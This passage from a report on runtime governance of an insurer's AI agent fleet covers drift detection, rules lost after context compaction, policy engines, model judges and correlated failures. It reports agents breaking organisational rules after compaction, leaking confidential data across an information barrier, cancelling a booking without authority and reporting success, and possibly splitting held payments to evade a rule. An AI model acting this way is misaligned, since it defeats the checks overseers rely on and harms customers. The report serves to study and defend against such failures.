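Şenol's paper also explains why a single conversation gives a detector so little to work with. Suppose accuracy is p₀ before a change and p₁ afterwards, and a monitor raises an alarm when the average over n answers falls too low. The smallest fall it can reliably detect is about

δ = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) / √n,

where σ is √(p(1 − p)) for each accuracy. The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With an accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, δ is 24 percentage points. A monitor that checks after every turn needs a stricter threshold, which makes δ larger. Pooling several conversations makes it smaller:

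| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable fall, one check | With 67 checks | Şenol's detectors in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | About 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The changes in his conversations were 10 to 30 points, too small for his detectors to find reliably in one conversation. When he pooled six conversations at a time, CUSUM detected all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. It also raised an alarm in one of the four stable groups, but four groups are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

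This is encouraging for a fleet, which handles many tasks at once. The same formula suggests that the insurer's staff could detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% by checking a single random sample of about 250 claims. However, they would need to know the right answer for each claim.

### Rules lost when software shortens the context

Long conversations can also cause an agent to lose its rules. When the context gets too long, the agent's software replaces older messages with a short summary, a process called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested what happens when one of the replaced messages contains a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company.

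The test ran seven models through 1,323 scripted episodes in a sandbox, where the software read the agents' tool calls but didn't execute them. In episodes with a rule, the agent received it, worked through some harmless tasks and then got a request that would break it. With the full conversation in the context, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

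Violations rose most, by 50 percentage points, for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database.

Chen also swapped the models that wrote the summaries. When GLM-5.1 wrote them, violation rates were between 7% and 13%, whichever of three models then acted as the agent. When DeepSeek-V4 wrote them, the rates were between 33% and 93%. Changing the summarising model could therefore make an agent less safe, even if the agent's own model and rules stayed the same. The registry's hash should also cover the summariser and its settings.

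*Governance Decay* measures a cause of drift and doesn't test a drift detector, but it suggests checking directly whether the rule is still in the context after compaction. In a set of episodes that included some with attacks, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where a judging model found the rule in the summary, and in 38% of the 315 cases where the model didn't find it. The judging model also needs checking, because when Chen compared three judges, one marked every summary as having lost the rule.

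Copying the rule back word for word after each compaction is simpler. This added about 47 tokens and cut violations to zero in the main test, and in a separate test agents still completed 99% of permitted tasks. Text that falsely claims to come from the operator can still sometimes override a rule restored this way. Compaction didn't affect rules in the system message, which some agent software keeps in full.

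The 30% figure doesn't predict what would happen in the insurer's fleet, because Chen deliberately made the summaries short. Violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit fell from 300 to 15. But the problem also appeared in small tests of widely used agent software. With the LangGraph framework, for instance, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 13 of 20 episodes. If the insurer enforces the same rule in a policy engine outside the model, the engine can still refuse the action, and CUSUM could detect the resulting rise in denials.

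### Measures that lack a test on real drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift cuts task success by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come entirely from a simulation of 847 workflows, and Rath calls the fall a projection. However, his limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, as if he had observed real systems. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but a simulation can produce a small p-value because its author built the effect into it.

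Rath's paper proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures where 1 means perfectly stable. An agent counts as drifting if the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for this rule. The index is insensitive to a single serious problem because no measure counts for more than a tenth of the total. If staff had to overrule every action an agent took, and the other 11 measures stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Even if measures fell to zero, it would take at least three to bring the index below 0.75 while the rest stayed perfect.

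*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that Wang's company makes for coding agents. The tool compares each user prompt with two lists of sentences, one describing good working habits and the other describing mistakes. It converts the text into vectors and averages the prompt's similarity to the three closest sentences in each list. The drift score is the average for good habits minus the average for mistakes, and a low score triggers a warning. Compass scores what the user asks for, so it could miss an agent that misbehaves after an ordinary request. It also scores each prompt separately and doesn't compare scores over time.

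Compass reached an area under the curve of 0.92 on 100 prompts that Wang wrote by hand, half good and half bad. This means Compass would rank a randomly chosen bad prompt as worse than a randomly chosen good one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang warns against using 0.92 to estimate how well Compass works on new prompts. After an earlier version misclassified some of the test prompts, he added ten reworded versions of them to Compass's list of mistakes, which raised the area from 0.84 to 0.92 on the same test. Wang reports 0.83 for prompts from real sessions in the abstract, but writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come.

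At its best threshold, Compass classified 84% of the handwritten prompts correctly. If it did equally well on good and bad prompts in real use, and 1% of prompts were bad, about 5% of its warnings would be right. Wang also tested whether warnings changed the behaviour of six models on 20 bad prompts. The average safety score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, which could be chance. One of four separate measures, resistance to inventing past agreements, improved (p ≈ 0.03), but this is weak evidence because four measures were tested.

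In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) used real conversations to measure how much a message reduces uncertainty about the next one when the previous message is already known. This figure should fall if an agent's software drops or misroutes information. It fell by 87% to 92% when they replaced messages with others from elsewhere in the same conversation, so the measure responds to a broken connection, at least an artificial one. None of the conversations contained a known case of drift, and the researchers state that they didn't test an alarm threshold, a false-alarm rate or a detection delay.

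### How providers learned of their own faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes real faults in a service with millions of users. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the replies worse. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of requests affected, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A second fault, introduced on 25 August, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third, from about the same time, could make the software discard the most likely next word.

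Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell the complaints from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations didn't show the decline users described. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also limited which conversations its engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

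Averaging may also have hidden the first fault. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test tasks but fails half of them on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would be 10.3%. By Şenol's formula, a single check would need about 55,000 tasks to detect that rise, but only about 160 if 16% of requests were affected. Individual users could have noticed much sooner, because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again for follow-up requests. A user who saw half their tasks fail would need only a handful of tasks to suspect a problem. This is another reason for the insurer to run individual tests alongside pooled ones.

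After these faults, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems its customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Even so, users were again the first to notice the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Those faults were in the coding product, while the earlier ones were in the systems that run the models. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

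Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why its checks missed the problems. The caching bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The instruction to be less wordy had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the product's system prompt, and it plans to release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version.

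OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They blamed several smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, some of which compaction had encouraged. Fitch, a Codex user, says the investigation missed at least one fault. By his account, a release on 1 October 2025 stopped programs that Codex launched from receiving some of the user's settings, which could make them much slower without an error message. He reported the cause 99 days later, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

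We can't tell from these cases how often providers' monitoring works, because companies rarely explain publicly the faults they catch early. Complaints are also an imperfect detector, since people may complain about ordinary bad luck, but they are easy to collect. The insurer could give claims staff a button to report a bad result, store each report with the trace and the agent's version, and monitor the rate of reports the same way it monitors denials.

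### Do thresholds transfer?

On the evidence so far, the insurer shouldn't assume that a threshold set on one model will work on another. Şenol's CUSUM with a fixed baseline raised no alarms in 12 stable conversations with GPT-4o-mini, but 3 in 12 with Llama at the same threshold. Part of the difference may be chance, since no alarms in 12 conversations is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 22%, and the threshold may have been too loose from the start.

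There is even less evidence on how well detectors transfer between kinds of work. Wang expects Compass to do worse in law, medicine and finance unless someone rewrites its lists of sentences for those fields. When he rewrote abstract maxims in the lists as concrete descriptions of tasks, the area under the curve rose from 0.51 to 0.79 on the handwritten test.

The CUSUM formula works for any agent, but the insurer has to set the baseline and threshold from the agent's own records, and recheck both after a change of model, summariser or type of work. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises a false alarm in no more than 5% of stable weeks, the insurer would need 59 such weeks without an alarm. A hundred claims agents on the same version produce that many in a single week, but one supplier fault could affect them all, so spreading the sample over several weeks is better. The insurer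 can then add denials to copies of those records to raise the denial rate from 1% to 2%, and record how many of the altered weeks set off the alarm and how soon.

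## Can a fleet fail in ways no single agent does?

A fleet can fail even if every agent in it passes its own checks. Agents that share a model, tool or prompt can all fail at the same time. Two agents can each take a permitted action and together break a rule. Decisions that look acceptable one at a time can add up to discrimination against a group of customers.

### When agents fail on the same day

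Suppose each of the insurer's 500 agents has a 1% chance of a serious breach on any given day. The fleet then averages 5 breaches a day, whether or not the agents fail independently. How far the daily count strays from 5 depends on ρ, the correlation between two agents' breaches on the same day. If every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation of the count is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]),

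where n is the number of agents and p is each agent's daily chance of a breach. The variance for independent agents is np(1 − p), and each pair of agents adds another 2ρp(1 − p). With independent agents the standard deviation is about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.05 it is about 11.3.

With a correlation of 0.05, when one agent has a breach, any other given agent has about a 6% chance of one that day instead of 1%. Because 500 agents form almost 125,000 pairs, even this small correlation can produce days with many breaches. For example, the fleet would have this correlation if it averaged 2.4 breaches on 19 days out of 20, and 53 on the twentieth because a shared component failed.

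A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count is three standard deviations above its average. For independent agents that means 12 or more breaches, which would happen by chance about once in 190 days. In the example with the shared fault, the count would pass that limit about one day in 20. It is better to keep this limit and treat an alarm as a sign that something shared has failed. If the insurer recalculated the limit with the larger standard deviation, it would rise to 39, and a day with 30 breaches would raise no alarm.

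Correlation also makes averages less reliable. In the same example, about one 30-day month in five would have no bad day, and in such a month the insurer would report an average of 2.4 breaches, half the true figure. A bigger fleet barely helps, so the insurer has to observe more days instead. On any one day, 500 agents give about as much information about the average as 19 independent agents (500/(1 + 499 × 0.05)), and no number of agents could give more than 20 would (1/ρ).

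The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the insurer can estimate its own by setting the variance of its daily counts equal to the square of the formula above and solving for ρ. It should use days with similar work, since changes in workload also make counts vary. It also needs a long record, because a month without a bad day would suggest no correlation even if the agents' failures were correlated.

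### Permitted actions that break a rule together

Suppose the insurer also owns an investment business, where one agent advises on takeovers and another trades shares. The advisory agent reads that a client plans to buy a company. It then asks the trading agent for a market summary and mentions the deal in its request, and the trading agent buys that company's shares. Each agent had permission for everything it did, but together they breached the information barrier, the rule that keeps confidential knowledge of a deal away from people who could trade on it.

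Kaptein and colleagues use a similar pair of agents to argue that governance has to cover the whole organisation. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out what a record must contain before anyone can say whether such a barrier held. Applied to the insurer, a check would need these facts:

| Shared fact | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Side of each source and recipient | The deal file is on the advisory side | Nobody can tell that a message crossed the barrier |
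| Access to restricted data | The advisory agent opened the file at 10:02 | The trading agent's trace looks normal |
| Delegations | The advisory agent sent a request at 10:05 | The two traces look unrelated |
| Derivation | The request contains information from the file | A leak looks the same as a harmless request |
| Period of the barrier | The deal becomes public on Friday | A lawful trade looks like a violation |

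Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared ledger that records barrier flags, delegations and the highest sensitivity of the data each task has touched. A policy engine can use this ledger to stop an agent that has read one side's data from acting on the other side. The engine can do this without tracing where each sentence came from, but it also blocks harmless requests.

To separate leaks from harmless requests, the insurer has to record what each piece of information was derived from. Janssen argues that the same list of actions, times and permissions could come from a day with a leak or a day without one, so neither analysing the list nor logging more of the same kind of data can show whether a leak happened. Janssen plans to test this by giving three panels of experts different records of the same cases, but has reported no results. Even a good record of derivation can miss text that a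 person copies from one screen to another, or a summary that loses the link to its source.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, measured how often agents break rules that only another department knows. In their main example, a research agent logs a bug fix for a secret project, and a marketing agent puts it in a customer email. The marketing agent can't be expected to catch this by itself, since the log entry would look the same if the project weren't secret. They wrote 200 workflows, 160 with a violation and 40 without, for agents in seven departments. Each agent knew only its own department's policies. Across eight models, the agents committed between 14% and 98% of the possible violations.

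The proposed defence attaches a signed tag to information when it leaves a department. The tag identifies the source, so it remains after a model rewrites "Project Titan bug fix" as "recent stability improvements". Before an agent sends an email outside the company, a helper program checks with the source department whether outsiders may receive the information, and gets only a yes or no.

This defence caught 96% of the violations, compared with 74% for a language model that judged each action without facts from other departments. The check added 106 milliseconds per action, which would total less than two minutes per agent per day for the insurer. Wrongly blocked work is a bigger problem than the delay. The published precision and accuracy imply that the defence blocked 10 to 12 of the 40 safe workflows, while the model that judged single actions blocked none. Wu and Gong designed the safe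 workflows to resemble violations, so ordinary work might fare better. They built both the test and the defence, and all the cases are synthetic.

The problem is wider than financial barriers. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives the example of a contact's phone number that one agent reads and another writes into calendar notes. According to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, checks on individual steps do the least to address leaks that build up from harmless contributions.

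### Decisions that discriminate in aggregate

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, argues that a population of lending agents can pass every individual check and still disadvantage a group. Its example is applicants with little credit history, whose creditworthiness is harder to estimate. A cautious agent lowers each applicant's score in proportion to the uncertainty of the estimate, then approves everyone above a threshold.

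Suppose the insurer's agents decide who may pay premiums monthly, and people with long and short credit histories are equally creditworthy. Estimated scores in both groups average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the approval threshold is 55. The agents deduct 2 points from people with a long credit history and 7 from people with a short one, so they approve about 62% of the first group and 42% of the second. They would still pass a check that people with the same adjusted score get the same decision.

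The example could happen with a single agent, so it shows a weakness in the check more than a property of fleets. The fleet still matters, partly because one agent may make too few decisions to reveal a gap between groups. With 100 decisions per group and approval rates near 50%, chance alone can produce a difference of 14 percentage points. Pooling decisions from 100 such agents reduces that to about 1.4 points, which makes a real gap of 5 points easy to see. Agents can also react to the same signal, such as rising losses, and all become more cautious at once.

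The paper tested this idea in a simulation of 200 lending components that grew more cautious over 400 steps. The gap in approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, although no individual check failed. When a fleet-wide monitor reduced the authority of some components and corrected their caution, the gap stayed at 5.2 points, close to the chosen limit of 5. But the components were simple formulas, not language models, and were designed to grow more cautious. The monitor also had immediate access to the true gap, which a real insurer wouldn't have.

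De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose several fleet-wide monitors. These would measure outcomes by group, look for similar cases that agents treat differently, and watch for agents that repeatedly come close to their limits. Another monitor, M₂, compares the mix of decisions across the fleet with the expected mix:

M₂ = 1 − D/ln 2, where D = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the observed share of decision type i, qᵢ is the expected share, and mᵢ is the average of the two. M₂ is 1 if the observed and expected mixes match and 0 if they have no decision types in common. Suppose the insurer expects its agents to approve 60% of applications, decline 30% and refer 10% to staff. If approvals fall to 50% and referrals double to 20%, M₂ drops only to 0.98, so the alarm limit would have to be close to 1 to catch the change. M₂ can also miss discrimination. If the agents approve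 70% of one group and 50% of another of equal size, the overall rate is still 60%, and M₂ stays at 1 unless the insurer counts the groups separately.

In a second simulation, M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation became observable, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. The simulated agents always changed their mix of permitted actions first, which favours M₂. The paper discloses these limits and the bank's interest in a good result. It proposes field trials to compare M₂ with simpler tests such as CUSUM, but none of the monitors has yet been tried on a working fleet.

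Measuring outcomes by group is the most direct remedy, but the insurer needs to know which group each customer belongs to, and that information may be sensitive, missing or wrong. Acting on an alarm also adds work for staff. If the insurer required staff to approve customer decisions made by a tenth of its agents, and one in 50 of those agents' actions was such a decision, staff would have 1,000 more decisions to review each day.

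### Mapping what agents share

A dependency map links each agent to everything it relies on, including models, prompts, tools, data sources and other agents. The insurer can build most of it from its registry and traces. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would also include shared memory and common feedback signals, such as the losses that made the simulated lenders cautious.

The map helps the insurer find components whose failure would affect the most agents, and after a failure it can narrow the search for a cause. Suppose 12 agents have a breach on one day, and 10 of them are among the 100 agents that use a new prompt. If the prompt made no difference, the chance of a cluster that large would be about 3 in a million. Even if the insurer checked 50 components for such clusters, the chance of finding one by luck would be at most about 1 in 6,000.

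The map must stay current, and it can't include what suppliers don't disclose. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A map based on suppliers' names would show two separate models, so the insurer should also compare how models behave on the same tests.

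### Do different models fail separately?

Using several models can limit shared failures. Suppose the insurer moves half its agents to a second model, and breaches in one half become unrelated to breaches in the other. With a correlation of 0.05 within each half, the standard deviation of the daily count falls from 11.3 to 8.2. But if the second model is less secure, with a daily breach chance of 2% per agent, the average rises from 5 to 7.5. The insurer also has twice as many models to test and baselines to maintain.

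Models from different suppliers are unlikely to fail independently. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Agreement was more likely between models from the same supplier, but also between more accurate models, so a company that buys the two best models may get less diversity than it expects.

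The same study simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But a customer whom one agent wrongly rejects may also be rejected by the next.

Measured differences between models may predict shared failures better than suppliers' names do. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of texts from 38 models to measure how much structure the texts shared. The pairs of models whose texts differed most had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose texts differed least. The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy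 and similarity of meaning. They tested models without tools, so the result may not hold for agents.

According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimated excess agreement can almost disappear when researchers choose a different baseline for independence. For instance, models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. The cause matters when the insurer looks for a remedy, because a second model won't help if the instruction is misleading. It matters less for planning, because staff face the same 53 breaches whatever caused them.

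Having several models check the same work can still help when their errors overlap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 agent-written programs, all based on one specification, on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another study, in which votes among five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent.

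The insurer could use such a vote before large payments, at roughly three times the model cost. It would be less useful for letters, because correct letters can differ in wording. If the payment rule is ambiguous, all three models may misread it the same way.

### Shared state as a target

The ledger that detects breaches of the information barrier also creates a risk, because it records which agents have handled which secrets. Even a flag that names a company could reveal a planned takeover. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a compromised policy engine could approve prohibited actions, and that its records contain the sensitive data it is meant to protect. They suggest storing the content of each step under stricter access controls than the flags and decisions. The insurer could also replace deal names with codes.

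The ledger may also be out of date. If the trading agent acts just after the advisory agent opens the deal file, the policy engine may check the ledger before the new flag arrives. Kaptein and colleagues report that the engine built by their company, Kyvvu, could miss violations this way when many agents act at once. Making each agent wait for the latest update would prevent this but slow the fleet down.

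Wu and Gong leave each department's facts where they are, which avoids a central store of secrets. An attacker who breaks into one department learns less, but the insurer has more helper programs and signing keys to protect. Someone who steals a key can forge tags, and someone who asks enough yes-or-no questions may infer what a department is hiding. The insurer could limit the number of questions and keep only barrier flags in a central ledger. The dependency map should also include that ledger, because every agent that relies on it could fail if it does.

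## How are rules enforced and updated across a running fleet?

Preventing a breach takes a policy engine that checks actions before they happen, because a ledger or a fleet-wide alarm can only reveal one. Every agent depends on that engine, so the insurer also needs a careful way to change the engine's rules.

### The policy function

In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues proposed a general form for such rules, which they call policies on paths. Each rule is a function

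π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where A is the agent with its registry entry, P is its path so far, and s* is the action it proposes to take next. Σ is shared state, meaning facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read from one side of an information barrier. The number is the probability that the action would break the rule.

Most useful rules return only 0 or 1. For example, one rule returns 1 if a high-risk agent is about to contact someone outside the organisation and its path contains no human approval. Ordinary permissions are a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action, so they can't express a rule about the order of steps. The engine can keep a short summary of each task, such as the number of steps and the most sensitive data the agent has read, and update it after every step so that it doesn't have to reread the whole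 path for each decision.

An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a rule in this sense, because the agent can still take the forbidden action. In tests reported in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in more than 98% of threatening episodes without the policy in its prompt, and in 13–15% with it.

### Scores and the risk budget

When several rules apply to an action, the engine combines their results into one violation score:

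v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Suppose the claims agent is about to email a letter at step 20 of a task. One rule scores outgoing messages by the sensitivity of the data the agent has read, here 2 on a scale of 10, and returns 0.2. Another compares the length of the path with a maximum of 200 steps and returns 0.1. The combined score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

This is the chance of breaking at least one rule only if the violations are independent. If breaking the second rule always meant breaking the first, the chance would be 0.2, and if the agent could never break both, it would be 0.3. The gap between the combined score and the true chance grows with the number of rules. Fifty rules that each return 0.02 combine to 0.64, but the true chance could be as low as 0.02 if they all respond to the same feature of the action. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large set of rules can block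 actions that no single rule would block.

The engine uses the score to decide whether to let the action pass, block it and end the task, or steer the agent by adding a hint or asking a person for approval. The organisation sets the thresholds to maximise the fleet's useful work while keeping the expected number of violations within a risk budget, B. If 500 tasks are in progress and their scores average 0.0004, the expected number of violations is 0.2, twice a budget of 0.1. The insurer would have to tighten its thresholds or stop some tasks, and the framework doesn't specify which to stop first.

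The budget covers only the tasks in progress at one moment, so it is less strict than it looks. If each of the 500 agents completes 100 tasks a day, a budget of 0.1 allows about 10 violations a day. The budget also limits only the expected number of violations, so it doesn't cap the actual number on a day when agents fail together.

Another problem is that the framework counts only the score at each task's last step. An agent that emails a confidential file and then closes the claim ends with a score of 0 under the sensitivity rule, because closing a claim sends nothing outside. The insurer could instead use the highest score from any step in the task.

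The scores also aren't probabilities yet. Reading data with a sensitivity of 2 out of 10 doesn't create a 20% chance of a violation. Kyvvu, the vendor linked to the paper, treats its own engine's scores as signs of seriousness because it doesn't have enough operating data to calibrate them. The insurer would need to check around 150,000 tasks and find about 60 violations to measure a true average of 0.0004 to within a quarter of its value. The budget is a useful way to think about the trade-off, but the paper doesn't test it, so it isn't yet a proven limit.

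### Checks before and after an action

Only a check that runs before an action can prevent it. This matters most when a tool carries out any correctly formatted request, even one that breaks the organisation's rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls the result a silent wrong state. For example, an agent cancels a booking it had no right to cancel, the tool returns no error, and the agent reports success. For one low-cost agent, 78% of observed failures were of this kind. The remedy was a fixed check that compared each proposed change with the current database before allowing it. Such checks added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions, so the insurer's payment system may be the best place for a payment limit.

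A check that runs after an action can examine the result. If a policy lookup returns another customer's file, only this kind of check can detect it, though the engine can still stop the agent from using the file. Checking afterward is also the only option when a supplier provides logs of its agent's work but no way to interrupt the agent.

Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, a post about its own product, lists four points at which to check an agent: the user's request, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a policy engine that checks each tool request at a gateway, outside the agent's code, so the security team can change a rule without asking every development team to release a new version of its agent.

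### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Kaptein and colleagues require this of every policy function so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the record. A language model acting as judge may give different answers for the same inputs, but it can apply rules that nobody has managed to write as code, such as a ban on letters that reveal too much.

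*NOMOS* (2026) compared the two approaches on airline customer-service tasks. For the fixed rules, a language model converted a written policy into rules once, in 40 calls, and the engine then applied them without a model. In the other approach, a model read the dialogue and judged each action that would change something. This took 347 calls in 250 simulated tasks and increased the average running time by 74%. At the same number of calls per task, an insurer with 50,000 tasks a day would need about 69,000 judging calls a day.

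Neither approach clearly did better on the tasks. The agents completed 47.6% of tasks with the fixed rules and 47.2% with the judge. They completed 32% of tasks in all five attempts with the rules and 38% with the judge, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from 6 points in favour of the rules to 18 in favour of the judge. The experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage for the judge.

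*ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges that its rules can be predictable and still be wrong, and recommends several kinds of test. In a mutation test, someone deliberately puts an error in a rule, for example by changing a £2,000 limit to £20,000, and checks that at least one test then fails. If none does, the tests wouldn't have caught a real mistake of that kind either. The paper also recommends test cases from people who didn't write the rules.

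Model judges make a wider range of mistakes. *AgentPolicyForge* tested several as external guards. One blocked few harmless requests but missed more violations, while another blocked many permitted requests without achieving the lowest rate of successful attacks. ToolGuardian's judge gave encouraging results, but it received well-organized facts about each tool, explicit policy guidance and a fixed answer format.

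Formal rules and a model judge can work together. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes rules in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, and replays a log of the agent's calls to determine exactly whether the agent broke them. A model judge covers the parts of the policy that the Lean rules leave out, and the paper treats the judge's results as approximate. The judge can overlook evidence that the software has checked, and it is the same model as one of the agents it grades.

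In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, a judge's verdict is another step on the path. The insurer could have a model read each letter and record its verdict, then apply a fixed rule that no letter is sent without a recorded "acceptable". An auditor can reproduce the rule's decision from the stored verdict, even though the model might give a different verdict if asked again.

### Responses between allow and deny

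Blocking a claim halfway through may leave a customer with neither a payment nor an explanation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six other responses:

| Response | How the insurer might use it |
|---|---|
| Pause | Stop the claims agent while the engine rechecks its authority |
| Escalate | Ask a claims manager to decide |
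| Narrow | Remove the agent's access to outside email after it reads a medical report |
| Modify | Replace a bank account number with a code before the estimating agent receives it |
| Defer | Wait for a fraud check, and reconsider if it hasn't finished by a deadline |
| Roll back | Return the claim to an earlier state and reverse what the agent did since |

In this design, a single component, the reasoning plane, makes each decision. The other four planes carry it out. They are systems most companies already have for controlling networks, identities, machines and data. If one of them can't do its part, the action normally doesn't go ahead.

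The design also limits what agents can gain by delegating. An agent has only the permissions that everyone in the chain behind it holds. If a claims handler can make payments but the claims agent can only read files, an estimating agent further down the chain can't make payments either, even if its own credentials allow it.

Tallam requires approval for a capability instead of a named action, so every action that gives money away needs approval, however small. If only large refunds needed approval, an agent might make several small ones or give the customer a credit of equal value. But Tallam's rule would send all of the insurer's routine payments to staff, so basing approval on a running total for each customer would probably work better.

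Tallam built the core of the policy engine and tested it on generated data. In 5,000 delegation chains, the engine always calculated the correct intersection of permissions, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the delegator didn't have. With 32 rules, a decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. At that speed, the insurer's 500,000 daily decisions would take less than 8 seconds of computing. The engine also responded as intended to some sample threats. For example, it narrowed an agent's permissions when the agent read a confidential file and then tried to send a message outside.

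These results show that the software matches its specification. The agents and the four enforcement planes were simulated, so Tallam couldn't measure how many attacks the whole system would stop, how much useful work it would prevent, or how long it would take to fetch the data for a decision. Much agent software lets an outside engine step in only at the tool call, so some of the earlier responses may be unavailable. Rolling back is the hardest response to provide because it requires a reverse action for everything the agent did, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Tallam therefore requires explicit authorisation before an agent takes such actions.

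### One rule change, from trigger to replay

Suppose attack tests after a model update show that a customer's message can now cause claims agents to pay into an account that an attacker has substituted. The insurer's 100 claims agents together make about 2,000 payments a day. A security analyst drafts a rule to hold any payment to an account added or changed in the past seven days until a claims handler approves the payment.

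The analyst could start from one of the templates that Kaptein and colleagues recommend, or describe the rule in ordinary language and have AWS's product convert it into Cedar, AWS's policy language. Either way, somebody should read the finished rule, because "changed within seven days" might mean seven days before the claim or before the payment, and the rule can apply only one of these meanings.

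The insurer then replays the rule on 30 days of stored traces, which contain 60,000 payments, and revises it:

| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Account added or changed in the past seven days | Account changed after the claim was opened |
| Payments held | 9,000 | 600 |
| Staff time at five minutes each | 25 hours a day | 1 hour 40 minutes a day |
| Known misdirected payments held | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

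The first draft held payments to almost every new claimant, because people usually enter their account details when they first claim. The second draft misses one known case but creates far less work. The analyst chose the condition after seeing these traces, so the insurer should check it on a later month that the analyst did not use.

Replaying recorded traces through a fixed rule can give the same decisions as a live check. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) ran a fixed check on 2,975 tool calls, once on completed traces and once in a simulation of live use, and every decision matched. The match follows from the design of the check and holds only if the traces contain everything the rule needs. If they don't record when an account changed, the insurer can't use its current database to work out what a live check would have decided.

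Replay doesn't show how agents would respond to the new rule. If the rule would have held a payment, the rest of that trace still records what happened after the payment went through. An agent whose payment was held might split it or send a cheque instead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses replay for scheduling work among agents, points out that stored history also leaves out requests that the old system rejected or that users never submitted. If the insurer has been sending difficult claims to staff, its agents' traces will make the rule look less disruptive than it is.

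### Silent trial and staged release

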